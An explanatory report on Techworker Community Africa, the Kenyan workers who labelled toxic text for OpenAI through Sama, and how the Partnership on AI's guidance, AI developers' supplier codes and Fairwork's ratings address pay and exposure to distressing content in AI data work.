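# Techworker Community Africa and the voluntary labour standards for AI data work

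## What is Techworker Community Africa, and what work led to it?

Techworker Community Africa (TCA) is a Kenyan organisation that campaigns for people who prepare and check data for artificial intelligence (AI) and offers to supply such workers to paying clients. Two of its five founders, Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, spent part of 2021 and 2022 on a project to label descriptions of sexual abuse so that OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from producing them. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco company with a Nairobi office. Both men have since said that the work paid badly and did lasting harm.

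Kenya has no law on data annotation, according to AFP. Much of the effort to make the work fair has instead gone into voluntary standards, which companies adopt by choice or by contract and which no public authority enforces. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that includes OpenAI, publishes guidance for companies that buy data work. Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, rates the companies that sell it. Some AI developers also have supplier codes, which set minimum requirements for their suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors. The history of TCA's founders shows in some detail what can go wrong, so it can be used to judge all of these standards.

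### From developer to worker

Data enrichment is human work that prepares, labels or checks data for AI systems. It includes outlining cars in a photograph and moderating content, which means sorting posts or passages of text by whether they break a rule. A data worker is anyone who does this work, as an employee or as a contractor paid per task. To label toxic content, some data workers must read or view material that is violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise distressing.

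Developers often buy this labour through intermediaries such as outsourcing companies, or BPOs (for "business process outsourcing"), which employ workers to do a client's tasks. Coda Story describes a Kenyan worker, Mercy, whose outsourcing job paid $180 a month, about a dollar an hour. She began on a project for an AI company whose name she did not know. Outsourcing companies have limited room to be generous. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), written after the death of a TikTok moderator in Kenya, points out that they compete for contracts, which they risk losing if they don't deliver high output on tight timelines.

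The other kind of intermediary is the cloudwork platform, a website that passes remote tasks to workers, who are usually self-employed. Kenyans who worked on Remotasks, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, told CBS News that it paid by the task and sometimes didn't pay them at all. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said the platform would close an account the day before payday and cite a policy violation. Scale AI replied that it had paid for all work done within its guidelines. Remotasks later shut down abruptly in Kenya and locked its workers out.

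Arguments about pay for AI data work refer to two measures, the minimum wage and the living wage. The minimum wage is the least an employer can legally pay, while a living wage, which is usually higher, covers a basic but decent standard of living for a worker and their dependents. A company can therefore obey the law and still pay less than its workers need.

### The OpenAI project at Sama

OpenAI wanted labelled examples of toxic text so it could build a filter. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. The dataset was too large to clean by hand, so OpenAI set out to train a second AI system to detect toxic text. People would label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and the detector would learn from the labels. OpenAI could then use it to catch toxic answers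 before they reached users and to remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

The fullest account of what followed is Perrigo's (2023) TIME magazine article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, which drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it tens of thousands of passages of text in November. Some passages came from the worst parts of the web and AI systems had generated others, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast that interviewed three of the workers by name.

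About three dozen people, or about 50 according to The Wall Street Journal, worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read each passage and gave it a category and sometimes a subcategory, such as incest. The work required both judgement and endurance. In March 2022 one labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply.

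Accounts differ on how much each person read. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. In an interview with the magazine writer Mojez, *The Human Cost of AI*, Okinyi put the number at more than 700 a day. These figures may not measure the same thing, because Okinyi was a quality analyst, a senior labeller who checked other people's labels, and the passages grew during the project from a sentence or two to five or six paragraphs.

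The evidence on pay is firmer. Perrigo found that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of around $70 for the explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. Mathenge recalled a lower figure than either account when he spoke to TheWrap, about $1 an hour.

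Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo compared the labellers' pay with the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist, $1.52 an hour. The lowest-paid labellers took home less than that, but the comparison is slightly unfair to Sama because a statutory rate normally applies before tax. In a statement that Condia quotes, Sama said it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double the minimum wage and "well above the living wage". The basic salary and the explicit-content bonus add up to about $240, which is within Sama's range, so the two sides may be describing much the same pay but comparing it with different minimums. The meaning of a company's living-wage promise therefore depends heavily on how the company calculates that wage.

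Sama provided counselling, but the workers who have spoken about it found it close to useless. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for a private session. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that counsellors asked him how his day had been. Mathenge thought the counsellor was unqualified. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Okinyi and Mathenge later signed a petition to parliament claiming that workers had no psychosocial support at all, which is hard to reconcile with the sessions they had described elsewhere.

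The workers report severe harm. Alex Kairu, who labelled violent text, had nightmares, became afraid of crowds, and asked his brother to keep him company before he slept. Okinyi could no longer be close to his stepdaughter because of what he had been reading about children. His wife left him, saying he had changed. He told TheWrap that he had insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. These are the workers' own accounts, not clinical findings, but they describe similar kinds of harm, and several workers gave theirs under their own names.

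### How the contract ended, and what the companies said

The project stopped early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that it cancelled everything as soon as its staff raised concerns. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Perrigo reports that TIME's exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February, may have been another reason. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Four employees said managers had told them this was because of the exposé.

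Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned. Most of the team moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling management that the work was bad but fed their families. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would leave content moderation. Fairwork (2025) still names it among the outsourcing companies whose workers have alleged mental harm and unfair dismissal.

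OpenAI said in its defence that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, let workers opt out without penalty, limited their exposure to explicit content and gave sensitive material only to people with special training. In its statement, OpenAI did not mention any step it took during the project to check that Sama was doing this. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had not known about the psychological effects.

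In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and their colleague Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. They asked for an inquiry into Sama and similar companies, a law on the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and an amendment to Kenya's occupational health legislation to list exposure to harmful content as a hazard (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). The petitioners sought a remedy in public law, while OpenAI responded by pointing to its own private standards. It told ITWeb Africa that it wanted the work done "humanely and willingly" and set its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators (*OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*).

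### What TCA is

Okinyi started Techworker Community Africa (TCA) in 2024 with his savings, according to TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024). TCA's website credits five founders: Okinyi, Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. It gives no work history for the last three, so only Okinyi and Mathenge can safely be connected with the OpenAI project. In his own accounts, Okinyi passed Sama's tests, trained for two weeks and then worked on sexual text for ChatGPT. Some write-ups mistakenly call him a former Facebook moderator, perhaps because Sama also moderated for Facebook.

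Through its non-governmental organisation (NGO), TCA teaches workers and students about their rights, helps them avoid precarious short-term contracts, and argues for better wages and mental-health support. TCA is also a for-profit data agency, and its website mentions a "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO), which usually means a group whose members make decisions through blockchain software. The agency offers clients teams of "1-4000+ workers", including content moderators. Okinyi's reasoning is that outsourcing companies keep too much of what the client pays. He told Mojez that TCA was developing a platform where clients could bring work directly to workers.

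This makes TCA a possible supplier as well as an advocate. If a developer hired it to label toxic text, TCA would have to set the wages and daily quotas, and a supplier code could bind it as it could Sama. It would also have a commercial interest in how such standards treat small agencies. These are reasons to ask TCA the same questions as any other supplier, though they don't discredit its founders' statements about Sama, most of which predate TCA. In its pitch to clients, TCA promises an equitable exchange of labour "quickly and affordably" but gives no pay rate or limit on exposure to toxic material.

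Reports of TCA's size differ by a factor of ten. CERECK's *AI, digital colonialism & social mobilization in Africa* (2024), an interview with Okinyi that appeared online in January 2025, describes TCA in its introduction as representing more than 400 workers. Okinyi says "4000 plus" a few lines away, and TCA's website also claims more than 4,000. The smaller figure probably refers to the moderators' union that Okinyi chairs, since TIME had given the union's membership as "more than 400" a few months earlier. The larger figure is TCA's own claim and seems to count both a loose community and a pool of available labour.

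That union is the African Content Moderators Union. Privacy International's *African content moderators form union* traces its roots to 2019, when Sama fired a Facebook moderator, Daniel Motaung, for trying to organise his colleagues. On 1 May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to register a union, and in September 2024 it was still working through the registration process. The Data Labelers Association, which AFP describes as a Nairobi labour group of 800, is a separate organisation. Its vice-president is Kanyugi, the former Remotasks worker, who brings experience of the platforms. The association was still campaigning in March 2026, when *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported on Kenyans' underpaid work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

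TCA still seems to be active in 2026, though there is little evidence of it. Sundance Collab's *Mophat Okinyi*, a profile on the Sundance Institute's learning site, presents Okinyi as TCA's founder and chief executive and lists a panel where he and Mathenge discussed a documentary about AI. It does not show whether the agency has clients or whether the platform was finished.

### Protections that the work calls for

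The Sama project suggests that a standard for work with toxic content would need to ensure that workers are warned before they are hired, can refuse the content, have limited exposure to it, receive care that continues after the job ends, and are free to speak.

The petitioners said their contracts did not adequately describe the work. A warning at hiring would not have been enough for some of them, and it has to be repeated whenever workers are moved to a project like this. Mathenge first labelled sensor images for self-driving cars, and Mulinya's team started on street scenes, before Sama moved them to OpenAI's text.

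A right to refuse does little for workers who lose pay when they use it. The explicit-content bonus made up more than a quarter of a junior labeller's salary and bonus combined, and Mathenge told TheWrap that during the pandemic any job was "a blessing in itself". Limits on exposure have the same problem, because commission for speed rewards people for reading more of the material that harms them. A cap on hours or passages would have to override the target.

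Care has to continue after the contract ends because the symptoms continue. Sixteen months after Sama's last delivery, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya, who had all left the company by then, told The Wall Street Journal that they were still struggling.

Many companies use non-disclosure agreements, contracts that forbid workers to reveal whatever the employer defines as confidential. Fear can also keep workers from speaking out, even without such an agreement. Perrigo's four interviewees would talk only anonymously because they worried about their livelihoods. Without them, TIME's readers would have had only Sama's account of how the counselling worked.

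## What do the Partnership on AI's guidance and developers' supplier codes require?

A company that buys data work affects workers' conditions even when it does not employ them, because it influences the price, the deadline and the instructions. The Partnership on AI's white paper of 17 June 2021, *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, advises these buyers on their decisions in order, from choosing a supplier and testing the task to setting pay, checking quality and closing the project. Supplier codes are written by buyers but put the duties on suppliers, who have to follow them.

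The white paper drew on interviews in 2020 and five workshops that autumn, which brought together more than 30 people from data-work companies, AI developers, civil society and labour organisations. Kristen Itani Koue of Sama and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI took part. The Partnership on AI noted that contributors did not necessarily speak for their employers, so neither company had committed itself to the advice. But an employee at each company knew of it five months before OpenAI began sending toxic text to Sama. The acknowledgements name 14 workshop participants, none with a job title that suggests data work. The paper's information about workers' experiences comes mainly from earlier research.

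### The five guidelines

The Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* condensed the white paper into two pages in November 2022. DeepMind, a British AI company in the same group as Google, helped to develop them. They are for the researchers and engineers who set up data projects, who should:

1. Pay every worker at least the living wage for the place where they live.
2. Run a pilot, a small version of the project, before launching it or changing it substantially.
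3. Choose suitable workers, using only criteria that are relevant to the task.
4. Provide clear instructions, which a representative group of workers has reviewed during the pilot.
5. Give workers a clear way to ask questions, report concerns and contest rejected work.

Buyers "must" pay the living wage and provide a way to ask questions, but they only "should" run a pilot. A way to ask questions does not guarantee an answer, and the Sama labeller who asked OpenAI about ambiguous consent apparently did not get one. The white paper advises buyers to arrange quick replies, but the two-page version does not.

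### Pay

The Partnership's rule on pay became stricter between the 2021 white paper and the 2022 guidelines. The white paper suggested that buyers make sure workers' contracts guarantee a living wage "or at least the local minimum wage". Under the guidelines, the legal minimum is no longer enough if it is below the living wage. The Partnership doesn't set a living wage figure. The white paper lists several sources for one, including the WageIndicator foundation, which covers more than 110 countries, and leaves the choice to the buyer, so two companies could follow the same rule and arrive at different wages for the same city.

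Many platforms pay by the task, so the buyer also has to convert an hourly wage into a price per task. Under the guidelines, the buyer divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a worker can finish in an hour. Suppose the living wage is 200 shillings an hour and the median time in the pilot is 3 minutes (half the workers are faster and half are slower). At 3 minutes each, a worker finishes 20 tasks an hour, so the rate is 200 ÷ 20 = 10 shillings per task. A worker who needs 5 minutes finishes only 12 tasks and earns 120 shillings an hour, 40% less than the living wage.

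The Partnership on AI discourages using "a simple median" because it could leave half the workers with too little. To bring the slower worker in the example up to 200 shillings an hour, the buyer would have to pay about 16.70 shillings a task, two thirds more. The Partnership doesn't specify which worker's speed to use instead, so the cost of the rule depends on which one the buyer chooses. The warning is also easy to miss, because it is in a footnote on the guidelines' web page and not in the two-page document.

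The time per task has to include reading the instructions, training and reviewing the work. If each worker in the example spends 30 minutes on instructions and then does 100 tasks, this adds 0.3 minutes to each task, and the rate at the median speed rises from 10 shillings to 11. Buyers should also keep measuring completion times during the project and adjust pay and targets. At Sama, the passages grew much longer during the project, so any rate or quota based on the first batch would soon have been wrong.

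The supplier codes set a lower standard for pay than the Partnership on AI's guidance. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct, updated on 15 October (OpenAI, 2026), requires suppliers to pay on time and obey minimum-wage laws. It mentions "fair compensation" but not a living wage, although OpenAI belongs to the Partnership. Google's Supplier Code also requires only legally mandated wages. In Kenya, the legal minimum wage may depend on which occupation a labeller's job most resembles.

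Neither code commits the buyer to paying a price that would cover decent wages. A code that binds only the supplier can't resolve a dispute like the one over OpenAI's hourly rate to Sama, because the buyer is also responsible for the price.

### Distressing material

None of the five guidelines deals specifically with distressing material, even though the Partnership counts content moderation as data enrichment and the white paper lists exposure to graphic content among the causes of workers' stress. The white paper offers only a little more. An annex on choosing a supplier tells buyers to consider "what policies and support are in place to protect workers" from violent or age-sensitive content, but doesn't describe what adequate support would be. The passage on assigning tasks cites research recommending that workers not get poor ratings or other penalties for refusing a task. That would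 help someone who can't face another description of child abuse, but a worker on piece rates would still earn nothing for the task they refused.

A pilot is not much of a safeguard either. Under the guidelines, it is meant to test the timing, instructions and software, and the people in the pilot have to read the material too. The white paper's advice on closing a project covers collecting feedback and recognising workers' contributions, but doesn't mention their health.

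The Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance*, released as a draft for public comment in August 2024, raises more of the right issues, as questions for buyers to discuss with suppliers. These include what mental-health support workers get, how they can move to a different project, whether the supplier tracks their keystrokes, who pays for wellness measures, and what the penalty is for failing to provide them. Under the draft, the two companies should also hold weekly discussions once the project is running, which can include lowering expectations if the work is too taxing. But the draft sets no minimum standard for suppliers' answers, so a buyer could learn that a supplier offers no counselling and still sign the contract.

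OpenAI's code has firmer rules. Section 4.2 covers "human data services", including labelling, content moderation and red teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour). Suppliers must assess and reduce the psychological risks of distressing content, and must disclose psychologically unsafe work during recruitment. They must provide training, regular breaks and appropriate notice of tasks, either rotate tasks or limit exposure, and offer confidential mental-health or psychosocial support where needed. Workers must have a way to pause or decline unsafe tasks without retaliation or "loss of legally owed pay".

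The same section requires suppliers' targets for workers to be reasonable and consistent with safe work. Quotas, surveillance and automated quality controls must be lawful, disclosed and proportionate, and suppliers may not use them to create an unsafe pace, discourage breaks or withhold pay they legally owe.

These rules address most of what Sama's workers complained about, but several have gaps that a supplier could use. The code sets no maximum number of hours or passages. It also lets suppliers rotate workers instead of setting a limit, so a supplier could move someone back and forth between text about sexual abuse and text about violence without reducing the amount of toxic text they read. Disclosure during recruitment would not warn workers like Richard Mathenge, whom Sama moved from other work to toxic text, unless "appropriate task notice" also covers transfers.

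The phrase "legally owed pay" may leave the largest gap. If a contract pays a bonus for explicit material, like the one at Sama, only to workers who do that work, a supplier could argue that it doesn't owe the bonus to a worker who declines.

Google's Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation, which were on its website in April 2024, are more specific. Job descriptions should state that the role involves sensitive content, and candidates should hear examples of it at interview. The same applies to staff who transfer from other work. Moderators should spend no more than five hours a day on sensitive content but receive pay for the full shift. They should be able to see a licensed counsellor individually for at least 45 minutes each shift. If they ask to opt out, the supplier should acknowledge the request within one business day, and the request should not affect their pay, benefits,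 ratings or job opportunities.

Google's standards would have addressed several of the Sama workers' complaints, but their scope is narrow. They cover moderators who have a Google badge or access to Google's systems, so a person who labels text on a supplier's own software could be excluded. Suppliers also decide whether to extend them to quality analysts, Mophat Okinyi's job at Sama. It isn't clear whether the standards are still in force. In February 2026, a Google web address for its wellness policy led instead to the general Supplier Code, where the listed hazards are physical, such as chemicals, vehicles and falls.

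| | Partnership on AI guidelines (2022) | OpenAI Supplier Code (2026) | Google Supplier Code (2026) | Google Wellness Standards (2024 copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Living wage | Legal minimum | Legal minimum | As in the Supplier Code |
| Warning about distressing content | No specific rule | During recruitment | No specific rule | In job descriptions, at interview and on transfer |
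| Refusing distressing work | No specific rule | No retaliation or loss of legally owed pay | No specific rule | No effect on pay, benefits, ratings or job opportunities |
| Limit on exposure | No specific rule | Rotation or limits, without a number | No specific rule | Five hours a day |
| Care after the job ends | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | At least six months |

OpenAI's code contains nothing on care after employment ends. Google's standards provide for at least six months of access to an employee assistance programme, which offers counselling and crisis support. Even this might be too short for people like Okinyi, who was still struggling more than a year after the project ended.

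OpenAI's code protects people who report concerns through official channels more strongly than those who speak publicly. Suppliers may not stop anyone from reporting concerns to OpenAI, a government authority or "another legally protected reporting channel", and they must not retaliate against people who report in good faith. They also have to respect the right to join a union and let workers talk openly with management about pay and conditions, within the limits of local law. Much of the public evidence about Sama came from workers who talked to journalists, but the code has no rule on non-disclosure agreements, and whether it protects workers who talk to journalists would depend on local law.

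### How buyers apply and check the rules

The Partnership's guidelines apply only to buyers that adopt them. DeepMind did, and *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022), a case study for the Partnership, describes the result. DeepMind already had an ethics committee for research on human subjects, but its rules didn't suit paid labelling, because research participants must be free to drop out and their payment can't depend on completing a task successfully.

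DeepMind therefore created a separate review. A team that wants data work done fills in a form, and staff from the ethics, legal, security and other departments compare the plan with the guidelines. A team with a strong justification can ask for an exception to any guideline except those requiring a living wage and a way for workers to contact the researchers. DeepMind also banned mass rejections of work without a reason and agreed to pay for workers' time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. It decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers receive cash rather than vouchers or gift cards.

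Some platforms disclosed only the country a worker lived in, so DeepMind used the national average living wage, which may be too low for someone in an expensive city. Platform and privacy restrictions made it hard to stay in touch with workers or rehire them. Some researchers worried about cost and delay, though early feedback from teams that used the process was generally positive. Jindal has no equivalent feedback from workers. She acknowledges that the effect on them was hard to assess and that the Partnership is "not positioned to audit" developers. The case study is decent evidence that a large developer can build the guidelines into its approval process, but it doesn't show whether anyone's working life improved.

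The Partnership has since tried to make buyers' practices more visible through voluntary measures. Its draft *Transparency Template* (2024) has questions for development teams about how they set pay, which source they used for the living wage, and whether they pay for training time and all completed work. In May 2025 the Partnership published a post on data workers and human rights. About a year later, its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* announced final versions of the template and the vendor guidance. The Partnership also promised to support an initiative by Business for Social Responsibility, a partner organisation, to form an industry working group and assess human rights across the sector.

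OpenAI has more leverage over its suppliers, because it can make the code a condition of doing business. Suppliers must monitor their subcontractors, keep records that demonstrate compliance, provide those records on reasonable request, and take part in audits that OpenAI or its agents initiate. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to communicate the code to relevant personnel and obtain a formal acknowledgement. Under the code, a supplier's management systems should be in proportion to its size, which would matter to a small agency such as TCA's if it worked for OpenAI.

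OpenAI largely decides what happens after a breach. The supplier must cooperate on a remedy within a timeframe that both companies agree, and OpenAI "may take appropriate action" if the breach is material or persistent. The present code entitles OpenAI to check on suppliers but doesn't oblige it to carry out audits, publish their results or compensate workers. OpenAI mentioned no checks of its own when it defended the Sama project. Workers can bypass their employer and complain through OpenAI's reporting site, anonymously if they wish.

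OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, refers to a Supplier Code of Conduct, so OpenAI had one at least nine months before the October update. No earlier text of the code seems to be publicly available, so it is hard to tell how much of it is new. Section 4.2 could be a recent response to criticism or have existed for some time.

Google also controls enforcement of its Supplier Code. It can request information, audit suppliers, and suspend or end a contract. Google's *Our approach to working with suppliers and staffing partners around the world* states that the company routinely vets every supplier and investigates compliance "when necessary", and that suppliers, as the employers, set wages and working conditions for their own staff. Suppliers should report to Google on the wellness standards more regularly, at least every quarter, but they write those reports themselves.

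Microsoft requires a representative of each supplier to acknowledge Microsoft's supplier code, complete a training course and confirm this every year. Suppliers must also train eligible employees and subcontractors on the code annually. These steps can show that people know the rules, but not that the supplier follows them. No public supplier code was found for Meta or Anthropic, though either company may have one or put similar terms in its contracts.

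## How does Fairwork rate data-work companies, and what has it found?

Supplier codes leave most of the checking to the companies that buy or sell data work, whereas Fairwork's researchers don't work for either. Fairwork scores companies out of ten and publishes the results so that clients, investors and workers can compare them. It can't fine companies or force them to give researchers access, so it relies mainly on companies' concern for their reputations.

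### How a company earns a point

Fairwork scores companies on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and each point has a threshold, usually a list of requirements that the company must meet in full.

Fairwork's researchers study contracts, policies and public information, ask managers for documents and explanations, and interview or survey workers. Fairwork (2025) explains in its second assessment of Sama that the interviews and surveys are meant to test whether policies work in practice, not to provide a representative sample. Outside reviewers then score the evidence independently. Before publication, the company sees a provisional score and can send more evidence or change its policies to earn points it has missed.

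Fairwork withholds a point when it does not find enough evidence to award it, so a missing point does not necessarily mean that Fairwork found a violation. A company can earn the second point of a principle only if it already has the first. Appen, an Australian-founded data company, showed Fairwork a minimum-wage policy for its platform but got no credit for it because it had not earned the first point, for paying workers on time and for all completed work.

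Fairwork has separate schemes for cloudwork platforms and for outsourcing companies such as Sama.

| Principle | Cloudwork ratings (platforms) | Fairwork AI principles (outsourcing companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.1 Payment on time for all completed work; 1.2 Minimum wage | 1.1 Minimum wage; 1.2 Living wage |
| Conditions | 2.1 Limits on oversupply of labour and overwork; 2.2 Health and safety | 2.1 Safe working conditions; 2.2 Paid leave and a safety net |
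| Contracts | 3.1 Clear terms; 3.2 Freedom to refuse tasks and work elsewhere | 3.1 Decent contracts; 3.2 Secure employment |
| Management | 4.1 Explanations and appeals; 4.2 Equal treatment | 4.1 Fair treatment; 4.2 Data protection, explanations and appeals |
| Representation | 5.1 Freedom of association; 5.2 Collective governance or bargaining | 5.1 Freedom of association; 5.2 Democratic governance |

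The platform scheme has no point for a living wage. For work paid by the task, Fairwork asks that at least 85% of workers earn the local minimum wage after costs. The Partnership on AI left open whose speed to use when setting the rate per task, but Fairwork has a formula based on the average. If the minimum wage is M an hour and workers finish A tasks an hour on average, the rate should be M ÷ 0.83A. The 0.83 allows for slower, less experienced workers. With a minimum wage of 200 shillings and an average of 20 tasks an hour, this gives about 12 shillings a task instead of 10. Someone who finishes only 12 tasks an hour would still earn just 144 shillings an hour. A platform need not always show what its workers earn, because Fairwork also accepts a minimum-wage policy as evidence.

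### Where toxic content enters the scores

On platforms, toxic content comes under threshold 2.2, health and safety. To earn the point, a platform must:

- have policies that protect workers from risks arising from the work
- have a process for identifying and addressing risks, including psychological ones
- warn workers of a job's risks before they accept it, for example that they might see violent content
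- provide clear reporting channels and documented penalties for clients who endanger workers
- protect workers' personal data.

The platform must first earn 2.1, which requires it to manage how it allocates jobs or how many new workers it takes on, to reduce unpaid searching and overwork. This requirement has little to do with toxic content, so a platform with excellent safeguards for moderators would still score nothing for conditions if far too many workers were competing for tasks.

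For outsourcing companies, point 2.1 covers toxic content directly, so this requirement does not depend on any other point. In the version Fairwork used for Sama, the employer must protect workers from high job strain, physical injury and secondary traumatic stress, which can follow repeated exposure to traumatic content. It must also warn workers of a job's risks before they accept it, limit working hours, allow breaks and accommodate shift workers with particular needs. A company could look after its moderators well and still not earn the point because of long hours.

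Fairwork has since tightened the rule. Under the principles in Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), companies must adopt "trauma-informed safeguards" for work with distressing content or stay out of such projects. Fairwork suggests eight measures:

- openness about the work during recruitment
- reasonable limits on exposure, with task rotation
- software features that reduce harm
- reassignment on request, without penalty
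- targets that account for difficulty and wellbeing
- mandatory training for moderators and managers
- confidential counselling
- a say for workers in health and safety measures.

This list resembles the human data services section of OpenAI's supplier code, and likewise sets no maximum number of hours. But its promise of reassignment "without penalty" is broader than OpenAI's protection of legally owed pay, and might cover a bonus like the one at Sama. Fairwork also added a rule to threshold 3.1 that non-disclosure agreements must not prevent workers from reporting health and safety concerns, seeking support or organising. The rule doesn't explicitly protect workers who talk to journalists.

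### What the platform ratings found

In its *Cloudwork Ratings 2025*, Fairwork (2025) scored 16 platforms, drawing on a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. None earned the point for collective governance or bargaining. The five best, with 7 or 8 points, were translation companies and freelance marketplaces. Platforms known for data work generally did much worse. Appen's platform scored 3, Clickworker scored 1, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 0.

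About 31% of respondents said they had experienced non-payment, and 38% late payment. Two fifths didn't know they could appeal against a platform's decisions. Fairwork did not seek a representative sample, so these percentages may not hold across the industry.

Eight platforms made 56 changes, a record for a Fairwork report. Elharefa, an Egyptian marketplace, made 14 of them and rose from 1 point to 8, largely by rewriting its terms of service. Fairwork cautions that someone still has to check whether the new rules benefit workers in practice. It estimates that the changes will affect around two million people. It got this figure by adding up all the workers registered on these platforms, so it is the number who could be affected.

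A point for health and safety can be weak evidence that a platform protects workers from toxic content. For example, Remotasks, the Scale AI platform that Kenyan workers accused of withholding pay, scored 2 points, both for conditions. Most of its relevant changes concerned the supply of work. It began moving idle workers to a secondary project, limited how long someone could hold a task without finishing it, and included time spent loading and reading a task in the base payment. The only change Fairwork lists under health and safety made the penalties for harassment and other problematic conduct explicit. Fairwork doesn't describe any counselling or limit on exposure to toxic content at Remotasks.

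The platform scored no points for pay, even though it made 11 changes in total. The score is consistent with the Kenyan workers' complaints but doesn't prove them, because Fairwork could have withheld the point for lack of evidence. Scale AI called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and pointed to its new notice period for contract changes, its support for workers with deactivated accounts, and an anonymous hotline. Fairwork recognised several of these improvements. But most thresholds are all-or-nothing, so a platform can make many improvements without gaining a point.

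### Sama's rise and fall

In early 2023, Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African offices. The company was already a certified B Corporation, a label for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers visited three offices in Kenya and Uganda that April and May and conducted 46 interviews. They reached some workers through Sama and others without its knowledge. They initially gave Sama a score of 0.

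Workers described unpaid overtime, sexual harassment and one-month contracts that were sometimes renewed for years. Some pregnant workers lost their jobs shortly before their due date and so missed maternity leave. Sama's senior managers said they hadn't known that one-month contracts were widespread. The researchers also found that Sama treated its living-wage figure as a guideline, and that pay could be substantially lower. This weakens the company's claim to have paid "well above the living wage".

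Cant and colleagues gave Sama their findings in August 2023. By December, Sama had made or promised 24 changes and its score was 5. It raised base salaries to its own living-wage figure, an increase of up to 15% for about 4,000 workers, and promised to make twelve-month contracts the default. Fairwork lowered the score to 3 in a follow-up completed in October 2025. The table shows both results alongside those for Appen's office in the Philippines.

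| Threshold | Sama 2023 | Sama 2025 | Appen office 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Minimum wage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 Living wage | 1 | – | – |
| 2.1 Safe working conditions | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2.2 Paid leave and a safety net | 1 | – | – |
| 3.1 Decent contracts | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3.2 Secure employment | – | – | – |
| 4.1 Fair treatment | – | – | 1 |
| 4.2 Data protection, explanations and appeals | – | – | 1 |
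| 5.1 Freedom of association | – | – | 1 |
| 5.2 Democratic governance | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

Sama lost the living-wage point because of how it calculated a living wage. The company told Fairwork that it followed the Anker method, a standard way of estimating the cost of a decent life in a particular place. Fairwork found that Sama had left out dependents' food costs, although food is usually the largest expense for a low-income household. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. Fairwork considers this too low compared with independent estimates but doesn't give one.

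It lost the point for paid leave and a safety net because its leave and health insurance did not cover workers on casual contracts.

Sama's minimum-wage point was also in doubt. Everyone was paid above the legal minimum, but workers said that compulsory activities, including correcting tasks, meetings and wellness sessions, could fall outside paid hours. Sama changed its overtime policy to count all of these as paid work, and Fairwork accepted the change as sufficient.

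Sama kept the point for safe conditions after extending its policies to cover task-specific risks and work-related mental illness. It also introduced automated targets based on a team's average performance. Fairwork counts this as progress, but if the target equals the average, roughly half the team may struggle to reach it in normal hours.

Sama earned the point for decent contracts because its contracts now lasted as long as the project. But it had not made one-year contracts the default, and it offered no permanent jobs, even to people who had worked there for years. Workers between contracts were on the "bench", waiting without pay to learn whether Sama would rehire them. Several workers said fear of ending up on the bench kept them from complaining.

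That fear also helps explain why Sama earned no points for management or representation. It had trained managers, set up complaint channels and adopted a policy on freedom of association, but workers still described bullying and threats of dismissal. One worker told Fairwork that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice". Sama had also stopped using screen-monitoring software, a step that counts towards point 4.2, but it couldn't earn that point without also earning 4.1.

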